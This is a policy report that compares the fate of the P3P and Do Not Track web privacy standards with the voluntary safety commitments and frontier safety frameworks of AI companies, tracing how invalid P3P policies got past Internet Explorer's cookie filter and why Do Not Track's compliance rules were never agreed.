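# What failed web privacy standards predict for voluntary AI safety commitments

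## What did the privacy standards promise, and what have AI companies promised?

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) and Do Not Track (DNT) were standards for giving people some control over what companies learned about them on the web. P3P dates from 2002, and DNT was first proposed in 2009. No law required companies to adopt either one. Both were machine-readable, so software could read and act on them without human interpretation. Both became ineffective. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have voluntarily promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold back any that they cannot make safe. The question here is how much we can infer about the fate of these promises from what happened to the privacy standards.

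### Cookies, tracking, and "notice and choice"

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website's server stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back with each later request to that server. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket, but cookies also let a company follow one person across many sites. Suppose a news page contains an advertisement from an advertising company's server. To display it, the browser contacts that server, which can store a cookie containing an identification number. If the same company supplies an advertisement on a medical site, the browser returns the number, and the company learns that one browser visited both pages. The news site, which the reader chose to visit, is the "first party", and the advertising company, which the reader may never have heard of, is a "third party". *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019),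 the final text of the Do Not Track standard, defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across distinct contexts (roughly, sites under different control) and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from.

Third-party tracking has continued after both standards ended. The Web Almanac's *Privacy* chapter (2025), part of a yearly survey of how websites work, found at least one third-party tracker on 75% of pages, with Google present on 61% and Facebook on at least 22%. Firefox, Safari and Brave restrict third-party cookies. Elsewhere, the Web Almanac reports that Google announced Chrome would block them too, then dropped the plan and left users to switch them off.

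US policy on online privacy has rested on "notice and choice", under which a company tells people what it does with their data and they decide whether to hand it over. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2012), by Lorrie Faith Cranor, the computer scientist who chaired the group that wrote P3P, traces the idea's history. International guidelines from 1980 had also limited what data organizations could collect and how they could use it. US industry dropped those limits and kept notice and choice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the shorter version in 2000. This approach was weak because it relied on people reading privacy policies. By one estimate that Cranor cites, it would take a person 244 hours a year to read the policy of every site she visited, even if she read each one only once a year.

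Many sites did not even give notice of their data practices. According to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), its chairman's Senate testimony, 92% of commercial sites in a 1998 sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Two years later 88% disclosed something, but only 41% met the basic standards for notice and choice. A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation alone would not work and asked Congress for a law. In 2012 Cranor described US privacy law as a patchwork with no comprehensive statute.

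### A description and a request

P3P was an attempt to make privacy notices work by having software read them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, issued it in April 2002 after five years of work. W3C (2002) described P3P at its simplest as a set of multiple-choice questions about a site's privacy practices. The company running the site answered them itself, in code, stating which of 17 categories of data it collected, for which of 12 purposes, which of six types of recipient would get the data and which of five retention policies applied. It placed the file at a set location on its server, where a browser could fetch it, compare the answers with the user's preferences and act on the result. The company could also write a short form, called the compact policy, which summarized how the site used cookies in a string of three- and four-character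 tokens. The server sent this with the page so that the browser could evaluate a cookie quickly.

Do Not Track (DNT) let users tell companies that they preferred not to be tracked. When a user switched the setting on, the browser added one line, "DNT: 1", to the requests it sent. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) called for a simple machine-readable way to express a preference, and DNT required no file to fetch or vocabulary to learn. The standard's main requirement for browsers was that they send the signal only after the user had deliberately chosen it, never by default. The company receiving the signal could change its behavior or carry on as before. W3C gave up on DNT as a standard in January 2019.

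### What AI companies have promised

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, at present the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first major promises about it to a government came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertake to:

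1. test models by internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its failures, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside thieves and from insiders;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report weaknesses;
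5. develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images came from an AI system;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are and are not suitable for;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

These promises differ widely in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to "work toward" something. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the wording is often too vague to show what a company must do to satisfy it. They also note that where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything then on the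 market, which excluded leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, the White House instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. Anthropic, which signed in July, and Nvidia, which signed in September, therefore made the same eight promises with different coverage.

The commitments also did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account, as Fortune (2023) noted the day they were announced. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found no explicit link between red-teaming results and the decision to release a model. A company could run every test, get alarming results and still release the model without clearly breaking its word. The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on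 the same subjects came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments closed part of that gap. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral and all seven companies in the July 2023 group. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, lists all eight White House subjects in one sentence as existing good practice, then goes further. Each company is to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain how it will keep the risks below them. If it cannot, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework describing how it would do this.

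That is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House text, though it leaves the companies some discretion. They set their own thresholds. Their approaches "may evolve" if the companies publicly explain why, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would do disproportionate harm.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that helped devise the idea, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025. A company usually starts with a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then defines a capability threshold,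 the level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company tightens its security and restricts what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. At the next level, "Critical", it must also have them in place during development. OpenAI is using this framework. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

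The frameworks also change often, and some changes have loosened the promises. Anthropic's has reached version 3.4, according to METR's list of *Published company policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

Unlike a framework, which sets policy for models in general, a system card is a document that a company publishes with a particular model, describing its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. In the sixth White House commitment, companies promised to report much the same information, including safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google, for example, disclosed in the model card for its preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattack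 skills, as Tech Policy Press recounts in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. This is the AI promise closest to P3P, because the company is again describing itself to people who cannot easily look inside it, although system cards are written in prose and no browser acts on them.

### What the law can do with a voluntary promise

Breaking a voluntary promise can be illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company that publishes a statement about its conduct and then does something else may have deceived its customers, even if no one required it to publish the statement. The FTC brought its first online privacy case in August 1998, against GeoCities, then one of the most visited sites on the web. A year later it settled with Liberty Financial, whose site for young investors had allegedly misled children by saying it would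 keep their survey answers anonymous.

Deception law of this kind needs a statement to work on, and it cannot make a company produce one. A site that posted no privacy policy told no lie. In 2000 the only sites under mandatory federal privacy rules were those that collected data from children under 13, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, which is presumably why the FTC had to go to Congress. (Section 5 bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but most of the commissioners evidently did not think that was enough.)

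P3P fitted this law rather well in principle, because a P3P policy was a company's own statement, which a regulator could compare with what the company did. DNT fitted it badly because the statement came from the user, and a company that had never said it would honor the signal misled nobody by ignoring it. For AI safety frameworks, deception law also creates an awkward incentive. It is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, so a company that worries only about deception law has a reason to be vague.

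### The hypothesis, and what two cases can predict

Three weeks after the White House announcement, Linda Griffin, vice president of public policy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared AI companies' promises with the web's history of self-regulation. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) called such promises a handshake agreement that companies were highly likely to break, citing decades of experience with companies that ignored rules they had written themselves. She did not discuss P3P or DNT. Cranor had noticed a similar repetition within the privacy debate in 2012, when new proposals for do-not-track signals reminded her of the conversations that had led to P3P. She thought the United States was more or less where it had been in 1996.

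Voluntary standards don't always fail. No law makes anyone write web pages in HTML, but people do it because browsers would not display the pages properly otherwise. This report therefore tests the narrower hypothesis that a voluntary standard loses force when companies gain little by keeping it, no regulator backs it, and its meaning is disputed. A standard loses force if companies abandon it, or if they keep using its words after it has stopped constraining what they do.

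HTML shows why the first condition matters. The second condition, regulatory backing, means that a public authority is able and willing to penalize a company that ignores or misstates a commitment. Without such an authority, Wang and colleagues observe, a company can decline to take part, claim to take part but do nothing, or do some of what it promised in a way that nobody can verify. They also see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different methods and keep to one approach across several countries, so failure is not inevitable. The third condition is agreed meaning, a shared and specific definition of what a signal or promise obliges the company to do. Neither a "DNT: 1" in a request nor a test result above a capability threshold protects anyone until people agree on what the company must do in response.

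Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. If we treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then see two failures out of two, the standard calculation puts the chance of a third failure at 75%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 99%. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats P3P and DNT as independent cases chosen at random. The same consortium ran both, both dealt with the same kind of tracking, and they are of interest because they failed.

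The prediction is therefore conditional. If the three conditions explain what happened to P3P and DNT, then AI promises made under the same conditions should weaken in similar ways, and promises that escape one or more of them should hold up better. A promise to publish a report on each new model may well fare differently from a promise to halt a dangerous one. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal first published in 2020, offers a partial comparison. Its design is nearly the same as DNT's, but California law requires companies to treat it as a valid request to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal data. The hypothesis would be doubtful if that legal backing had made no difference, or if AI companies kept costly promises for years with no regulator behind them and no agreement on what the promises meant.

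## How did P3P work, and why did its statements stop meaning anything?

P3P grew out of a scheme for labeling web pages by how suitable they were for children. At an FTC workshop in June 1996, Paul Resnick, who co-chaired the labeling work, suggested that similar labels could describe what websites did with personal data, and that people might then negotiate with the sites over it. Cranor (2002) recounts in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* that many of the designers at first imagined browsers and sites exchanging rounds of offers and counteroffers. The working groups cut this to a single round, in which the site made all its offers at once. Later they removed negotiation altogether, partly so that a company could use P3P without adding special software to its servers. They also removed a mechanism for handing over the user's data once the two sides had agreed.

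That left P3P as a format in which a company described its own practices. It could change the company's behavior only if customers read the description and shopped elsewhere, browsers blocked cookies because of it, or regulators caught a lie in it. In practice, nearly all the response came from browsers, and a false description could easily get past them.

### What a policy contained

A full P3P policy was a file in XML, a format that labels each piece of information with a named tag. The company first gave general facts, such as its contact details, the location of its ordinary-language privacy policy, and which of six levels of access people had to their own records. It then wrote one or more "statements", answering P3P's multiple-choice questions for one set of data in each. The categories of data included purchases, health and political affiliation, and the purposes ranged from providing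 the service the user requested to telemarketing. A shop could write one statement for its server logs and another for registered customers' names and addresses, and it could mark a purpose as opt-in or opt-out.

The compact policy condensed all this into one line of tokens about cookies. A fourth letter on a token showed whether the practice happened always (a), only if the user opted in (i), or unless the user opted out (o). Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) found the policy "NOI DEVa TAIa OUR BUS UNI STA" 359 times in *Token Attempt*, the largest study of compact policies discussed here.

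| Token | Subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NOI | Access | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| DEVa | Purpose | Research and development, without connecting the data to the visitor (always) |
| TAIa | Purpose | Customizing the site for the current visit only (always) |
| OUR | Recipient | The company, and firms that help it fulfill requests and may not use the data for anything else |
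| BUS | Retention | The site's full privacy policy explains how long it keeps the data |
| UNI | Category | Login names and other identifiers, except government and financial account numbers |
| STA | Category | Cookies and similar mechanisms |

In other words, the site gives the browser an identifier, uses it for research and to adjust pages during the visit, and shares it only with contractors. The policy is valid and fairly reassuring. Its weak spot is the retention tag, BUS, which refers the reader to another document to find out how long the data is kept. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) compared the full P3P policies of 21 popular sites with their written privacy policies. Eleven of the sites used retention tags that required a written timetable for destroying data, and none of the 21 had published one.

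### Why Internet Explorer accepted nonsense

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6, the first major browser to use P3P, in the summer of 2001, months before W3C finished the standard. Under the default privacy setting, which the vast majority of users never changed, the browser rejected any third-party cookie that arrived without a compact policy. It also rejected third-party cookies whose compact policies Microsoft classed as "unsatisfactory", which meant that the cookie collected personally identifiable information without giving users a choice. It kept unsatisfactory first-party cookies only for the session. The browser ignored the full policy when making these decisions.

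This gave companies a strong reason to use P3P, because one of the most widely used browsers blocked an advertising network's cookies if the network sent no compact policy. Cranor credits Microsoft's rule with spreading P3P among advertising networks and other heavy users of third-party cookies.

But IE only searched each policy for combinations of tokens on a list of bad ones, and accepted the cookie if it found none. It didn't check whether the tokens existed, whether the required ones were present, or whether they contradicted each other. P3P's rules made this worse by requiring software to treat an unrecognized token as absent, and an absent token meant that the site did not engage in the practice. (Readers of AI companies' system cards also have to work out what an omission means.) A compact policy consisting of one made-up word was therefore equivalent to a declaration that the cookie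 collected no data, for no purpose and for no recipient.

Several large companies sent policies like this. Amazon's entire compact policy was "AMZN", and the film database IMDb used "IMDB". Facebook's was "HONK" when Leon and colleagues did their preliminary work in 2009.

If a company collected identifiable data with no opt-out and admitted it in the correct tokens, IE blocked its third-party cookies. A company with the same practices could send "HONK" instead and keep them. Companies therefore benefited from sending a policy whether or not it was true, except that truthfully disclosing practices Microsoft considered unsatisfactory got their third-party cookies blocked.

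### What was in 33,139 compact policies

Leon and colleagues measured how common bad policies were, starting with 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the records of Privacy Finder, a search engine that Cranor's group had built to show P3P information beside its results. They added the sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals, the 100 most-visited sites, and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their software visited every address and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them.

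Software cannot tell whether a company follows its privacy policy, so the researchers looked for errors visible in the tokens. They counted a policy as faulty if it contained an invalid token, lacked a required one, or combined tokens that could not both be true, such as one for keeping no personal information and another for keeping it indefinitely. They found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%, not counting one very common mistake that didn't change the meaning.

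The 34% is a minimum for false or faulty policies, since a false policy written in error-free P3P would pass all these tests. But it probably overstates the share of companies at fault, because six domains, some hosting many sites, accounted for 40% of the invalid policies. The error rate fell to 24% when the researchers counted by domain. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that W3C required to accompany a compact one.

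IE would have rejected 263 of the 11,176 invalid policies and let through the other 97.6% (the paper rounds this to 98%). Of the 21,963 policies without errors, it would have rejected 118 and let through 99.5%. Since almost any policy was accepted, the browser was in effect testing only whether a site had sent one.

It's harder to say how much of this was deliberate. The token for making decisions about identified individuals is easy to misuse, and 40% of the sites that misused it had also published a full policy, which suggests that they were trying to comply and got confused. About 7% of sites with invalid or missing tokens had published a full policy. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid the cookie filter and did not consider whether their policies were accurate.

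Many of those administrators had simply copied what they found online. The invalid policy "CAO PSA OUR" turned up 2,756 times, nearly a quarter of all the invalid policies, and the researchers traced it to Microsoft's own support site. IE sometimes treated a page inside a frame as third-party even when it came from the same server as the page around it, and Microsoft recommended these three tokens as a workaround. They include nothing about what data the site collects or how long it keeps it. The company that built the filter was thus also publishing instructions for getting past it. (Microsoft removed the page shortly after the study appeared, according to Cranor.)

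Another popular policy came from a 2002 post on a blog run by the technology publisher O'Reilly. The post's author promised that the policy "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times, on 13% of the sites, and contained none of the errors that the researchers tested for. They examined 30 of the sites by hand and found no written privacy policy on half of them. None of the written policies they did find properly matched the tokens.

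The obvious remedy was for Microsoft to make IE reject invalid policies. Leon and colleagues favored that, and it would have caught "AMZN", but they acknowledged that less detectable errors might then increase. The O'Reilly policy suggests how easily that could have happened, because a company that wanted its cookies accepted could have copied a valid set of tokens instead of an invalid one. Somebody would have had to compare the tokens with what the company did to catch that.

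Of the sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal, 391 had compact policies, and 134 of those (34%) contained errors, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. TRUSTe responded that it did not routinely review P3P policies and did not expect to start. Facebook, which had a TRUSTe seal, responded to the study by replacing its tokens with a link to an explanation and an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy. This was more candid, but IE couldn't interpret the sentence and kept accepting the cookies.

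The full policies had problems too. Cranor and colleagues tested 14,720 of them in 2006 and found syntax errors in 73%, though most were trivial, such as referring to an outdated version of the standard. About 9% of the policies had errors serious enough to stop software from evaluating them. The mismatches between P3P policies and written policies at the 21 popular sites were more worrying. Students translated each site's written policy into P3P's vocabulary, and the researchers compared the translation with the P3P policy that the site had published. They found conflicts at all 21 sites, 217 in total.

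Yahoo's P3P policy made the company look worse than its written policy did, because it declared more kinds of data collection and sharing, perhaps to cover the many businesses whose sites Yahoo hosted. But eleven of the sites said in their written policies that they shared data with third parties and left this out of P3P. The bank Wachovia declared in P3P that it did not contact customers for marketing, but wrote in its English policy that it did. It also denied having a P3P policy, both on its website and in email from its customer service department.

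Most of the conflicts would not have changed a site's overall Privacy Finder rating. P3P also did some good by requiring an answer about data retention. Twelve of the 21 companies disclosed in P3P how long they kept data, but not in their written policies.

### Too complicated, and not expressive enough

Critics said P3P's vocabulary was too complicated, and also too crude for companies to describe their practices accurately. Both complaints had some merit.

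The list of recipients shows how the complications arose. Some members of the working group thought users only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Company representatives wanted to distinguish among parent companies, subsidiaries, business partners, firms with similar privacy practices and so on, presumably because they expected users to mind some of these less than others. At one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient. The group settled on six, and when she later built software to show P3P policies to ordinary users, she found no use for more than three. Companies also had trouble with the distinctions among purposes. P3P had four purposes for profiling users and a fifth for customizing a visit without building a profile, and confusion among these caused more than 70% of the conflicts about purpose at the 21 popular sites.

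The opposite complaint was that some choices combined things users would want to keep separate. In his critique *Promises, Promises, Promises*, Oram (2000), an editor at O'Reilly, gave the example of the narrowest type of recipient, the company itself and its agents. He pointed out that after a few mergers in the financial industry, a customer's data could travel from a mutual fund to a bank to a life insurer without leaving that category.

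The compact policy had a worse version of this problem because it had no separate statements. Suppose a site shared anonymous information about its users' tastes but not their contact details. Its compact policy could only list both kinds of data and indicate that data was shared, as if the site shared everything. An honest company could therefore look worse than it was and have its cookies blocked as a result. The designers drafted a fix in 2006 for the next version of P3P, but W3C never completed that version.

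Still, these disputes don't explain "HONK". Cranor observes that few critics gave concrete examples of practices that P3P couldn't express, and in 2012 she thought the ten-year-old vocabulary still covered most of what companies did. The working group had also settled some difficult definitions. American members and European data protection officials disagreed for a long time about whether data identifies someone if identification is only theoretically possible, and whether it matters who could do it. They eventually agreed that it does if the company collecting the data could reasonably use it to identify a person.

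P3P shows that a standard can fail even when its terms are fairly well defined on paper. Each token had a published definition, and W3C ran a free online tool that checked policies for errors. Confusion over profiling made some policies unreliable, but P3P failed mainly because of the other two conditions in the hypothesis: companies gained little from accuracy, and no regulator was checking.

### The charge that P3P delayed legislation

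Some privacy advocates opposed P3P because they thought companies would use it as an excuse to put off enforceable privacy rights. In June 2000, the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters argued that it was already delaying effective political solutions.

There is decent evidence that companies were using P3P this way. McGeveran's December 2001 law review article, *Programmed Privacy Promises*, cites newspaper reports from March 2001 that computer industry lobbyists were arguing that P3P made web privacy laws unnecessary. According to one report, Microsoft was promoting P3P to help the industry ward off new laws from Congress. Oram noted that the first working group meeting was announced just in time for a 1997 FTC privacy workshop, and thought the prospect of P3P may have helped persuade the agency to endorse self-regulation.

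P3P's supporters replied that they had never offered it as a substitute for law. The specification stated that P3P had no technical way to make sites follow their policies, and that laws and self-regulatory programs could provide enforcement. Some of the privacy advocates who had helped draft it wrote that P3P could not protect privacy without a regulatory or policy context, and conceded that others had "over-hyped" it.

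I think this is a good defense of the designers, but their critics mostly worried about what lobbyists would do with the standard, and they seem to have been right about that. It's unclear whether the lobbying made a difference, because Congress might well have failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law anyway. But the supporters' own position depended on enforcement from outside P3P, which never came.

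### Interest faded before the numbers did

In 1997 the technology analyst Esther Dyson warned that industry disclosure schemes tend to fail without strong pressure from government or the public, because companies are too busy to adopt them and customers ignore the information. Cranor thinks this is roughly what happened to P3P. P3P began as a response to interest from Congress and the FTC, but by the time W3C published it in 2002, that pressure had subsided and most companies had lost interest. Some adopted it anyway to present themselves as leaders on privacy. Most other adopters wanted to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. The working group on the next version closed in 2006 because too few companies took part.

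P3P use was still rising. In 2006, Cranor and colleagues rechecked more than 5,000 sites from a 2003 study and found that the share with P3P policies had grown from 10% to 14%. Of the 30,000 sites that AOL's search users clicked on most, 8.5% had P3P policies in December 2005 and 9.8% had them a year later. Popular sites and online shops were more likely to use P3P.

Within the first figure, adoption grew by far the most on a list of US government sites, from 2% to 32%, probably because a law passed in 2002 required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. That is about 97 more government sites, in a sample whose net gain was about 148. News sites also rose, from 9% to 14%, but online shops slipped slightly, and adoption on a list of the most popular commercial sites fell from 31% to 25%. This pattern gives some support to the idea that legal backing matters for adoption,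 but the figures don't show whether the agencies' policies were accurate.

IE and Netscape 7 were the only browsers with built-in P3P support; Firefox, Safari and Chrome never added it. IE users could request a privacy report on a site, but the menus did not mention P3P. When Cranor informally polled hundreds of people at her talks, almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of P3P.

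An experiment by Cranor's group suggests that people did care about privacy and that a better design could have helped. The researchers invited 89 people to a laboratory to try out a shopping search engine. Each participant searched for two products, one of which the researchers expected to raise particular privacy concerns, and bought them from sites in the results with their own credit card and real billing details. The researchers had arranged for the merchants to adjust their prices slightly so that the sites with the best privacy policies charged the most.

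Some participants saw no privacy ratings, and most of them bought from the cheapest sites. Others saw a simple meter that rated each site's privacy policy, and a significant number of them paid extra to buy from a more protective site, especially for the sensitive product. The ratings had the most influence when they appeared in the search results, before participants clicked through to a merchant.

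This was a small study, and its participants saw privacy ratings more prominently than any IE user did. Still, it is evidence that P3P's original theory was at least possible, and that a company with good privacy practices could have won customers by showing them in the right place. The experiment also depended on the researchers' choice of merchants. On the open web, a site could earn a good rating by publishing a false policy, so shoppers might have paid more without getting any more privacy.

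### Why nobody paid for a false policy

Lawyers noticed early that a P3P policy might create legal liability. In August 2001 the Texas lawyer Benjamin Wright asked W3C's public mailing list about escaping this liability by adding a made-up token, "DSA", to the end of a compact policy (Wright, 2001). The company using it would explain elsewhere that DSA meant it disavowed any legal liability for the tokens. Under the specification, software was supposed to ignore tokens it did not recognize, so IE would presumably still accept the cookie.

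Cranor (2001) replied the same day that this would violate the specification. A full policy could include extra terms that software had to understand, but a company that used them was not allowed to summarize the policy in compact form. Wright reasonably asked whether an administrator who could not write a compact policy was forced to publish an inaccurate one, since IE would otherwise block her cookies. By January 2002 he was selling a monograph on the subject for $49.95. Cranor (2002) told the list that his token basically meant "just kidding", and that many people thought the FTC would consider it deceptive.

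Wenning (2002), W3C's policy analyst, wrote that the legal value of a P3P statement depended on the jurisdiction and had yet to be worked out. At a W3C workshop that November, speakers from the European Commission, the Ontario privacy commissioner's office and the New York attorney general's office said more firmly that a P3P policy bound a company just as much as a written one, because consumers could be expected to rely on either. Their view was not a court ruling, however, and as of June 2012 Cranor could find no public enforcement action by any regulator over a P3P policy.

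The FTC appears to have had the authority to act, but Cranor points out that it lacked the staff to pursue every privacy complaint, and there were thousands of faulty policies. I suspect P3P cases also looked awkward to prosecute. A regulator would have had to use the rules on missing tokens to explain why "AMZN" was misleading, even though the statement was read by browsers and hardly any customer had ever seen it. More conventional false policies would have been easier to prosecute, but proving one false required finding out what the company really did with its data.

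In March 2011 a group of users sued Amazon, alleging among other things that its compact policy got around their browser settings. A judge dismissed the case that December, largely because the users had not alleged any harm. They revised the complaint, and in June 2012 the judge allowed one claim to go ahead. Other users sued Facebook and Google over their P3P policies in early 2012.

That August the FTC did penalize Google for getting past a browser's cookie filter, but the browser was Apple's Safari, which did not use P3P. Safari blocked most third-party cookies by default but made an exception when a user submitted a form. Once it had accepted one cookie from a domain, it accepted others from that domain. The FTC (2012) explained that Google used code to simulate a form submission. Safari then accepted a temporary cookie from DoubleClick, Google's advertising network, which allowed DoubleClick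 to set its tracking cookie as well.

The case was easy to bring because Google had made a specific, false claim in English to the people affected. On a page explaining how to opt out of DoubleClick's targeted advertising, Google told Safari users they didn't need to do anything, because the browser's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing as setting the opt-out cookie."

Google was already under an FTC order. In October 2011 it had settled charges over its social network, Buzz, and agreed not to misrepresent how much control users had over the collection of their information. The FTC charged that what Google told Safari users violated this part of the order. It alleged that Google also violated the order by claiming to follow an advertising industry code that required members to disclose their data practices. Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, which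 the FTC called its largest penalty ever for violating one of its orders. Google did not admit liability. A federal court approved the settlement on November 16, 2012.

At the time, Google was also sending IE a P3P compact policy similar to Facebook's English sentence, which the press noticed after the Safari trick was discovered in February 2012. Google had got around the cookie filters of two browsers in the same period, and the FTC fined it over Safari, where it had made a plain promise to users. But the penalty was for violating the Buzz order, and without that order the false sentence about Safari might have cost Google much less. The case is therefore not a clean test of whether readable promises are easier to enforce than machine-readable ones.

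## Why did nobody agree on what Do Not Track meant?

P3P gave companies a large vocabulary, which many of them used to publish nonsense. Do Not Track, by contrast, was a single bit sent by the browser, and Mozilla needed only 13 lines of code to send it. It was much harder to decide what a company had to do when it received the signal. Advertisers, browser makers, regulators and privacy advocates began arguing about this at W3C in 2011. When W3C gave up in 2019, hardly any company had accepted an answer.

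### One bit out, one letter back

Besides "DNT: 1", a browser could send "DNT: 0", meaning that the user was willing to allow tracking. If she had expressed no preference, it sent neither. The designers also wanted companies to reply. In the final text, Fielding and Singer let a company post its answer in a file at a fixed address on its server, or attach a one-letter code to the page it sent back. These were the main codes:

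| Reply | What the company claimed |
|---|---|
| N | It does not use the data for tracking |
| T | It might track, perhaps only for purposes that a set of rules allows |
| C | It believes the user has already consented to tracking |
| P | It will not use the data until it has checked for consent, and will delete or de-identify the data within 48 hours if there is none |
| D | It is unable or unwilling to respect the signal |

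A company that replied D had to explain why in its privacy policy, and the designers assumed that few companies would send that reply. But a company could also ignore the system and send no reply. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) reports that no browser displayed the replies unless the user installed an add-on, so few users would have noticed the difference.

Fielding and Singer also did not specify what a company had to do to comply. A company could instead link to whichever rules it claimed to follow. An advertising network could therefore answer T, link to its own trade association's code, and meet every requirement of the signal standard while tracking as much as that code allowed.

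### Two documents

This gap was deliberate. W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group, which first met in September 2011, split its work between two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression* would define the signal and the replies, and *Tracking Compliance and Scope* would define what companies had to do. The group published first drafts of both that November.

Work on the signal went fairly smoothly. In Consumer Watchdog's *Is a Do Not Track Agreement Possible?*, a participant reported that the document on the signal was nearly worked out, but that "widely divergent" understated the disagreement over compliance.

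*AI-Control*, a workshop paper on opt-out signals (Gahnberg, 2024), explains well why the format of the DNT signal was easier to agree on than compliance. Everyone who uses the Internet Protocol gains from using the same version, and nobody gains by departing from it. The same was true of the signal's format, since browsers had already started sending it and it made little difference to an advertiser whether the line read "DNT: 1" or something else. Compliance was different because a company could gain by ignoring the signal. An advertising network that stopped tracking would give up data that its competitors went on collecting.

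Splitting the work let the easy half proceed first, so browsers offered a switch called "Do Not Track" years before anyone had settled what it did.

### Stop collecting, or stop targeting?

DNT began in 2007 as a proposal by ten consumer groups for a national Do Not Track list, modeled on the Do Not Call list, the US register of people who don't want telemarketing calls. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the working group chairs' history of the dispute, notes that these groups expected people on the list to keep seeing advertisements. The groups objected to the persistent identifiers that let a company recognize the same computer again. In February 2009 FTC staff recommended that companies give people a choice about the collection of data for behavioral advertising, which is advertising selected using a record of someone's browsing. Partly in response, browsers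 began to include DNT in late 2010.

The advertising industry already had an opt-out, run by the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of US media and marketing trade associations. A user who clicked on its AdChoices icon could tell member companies to stop using her browsing to select advertisements, but they could still collect the data. The opt-out was a cookie, so it disappeared when she deleted her cookies, unless she had installed a plug-in to preserve it. The industry tended to see DNT as another way to make this choice, or, as a writer in the trade magazine *AdAge* put it in early 2012, "do not target".

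That February, at a White House event on privacy, the major browser makers agreed to support DNT. The DAA promised that within nine months it would add browser signals to the tools consumers could use to express their preferences "under the DAA Principles". The FTC accepted this promise, which was about targeting, and reported in March that the DAA had committed to honor the browser tools. But in the same report, the commission wrote that an effective system must go beyond targeted advertising and stop the collection of behavioral data, except where collection fitted the context, as in preventing click fraud.

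The difference matters to people who worry about the records themselves. Under "do not target", a woman who reads about a disease sees no advertisements for treatments, but an advertising company may still hold a list of the pages she read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that governments regularly obtained such records and that companies could change their policies later. Industry representatives replied that the internet needed some collection to work, and that much of it was valuable. In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes describe a deep ideological divide in which one side thought merely collecting the information was wrong and the other thought using it was a business necessity.

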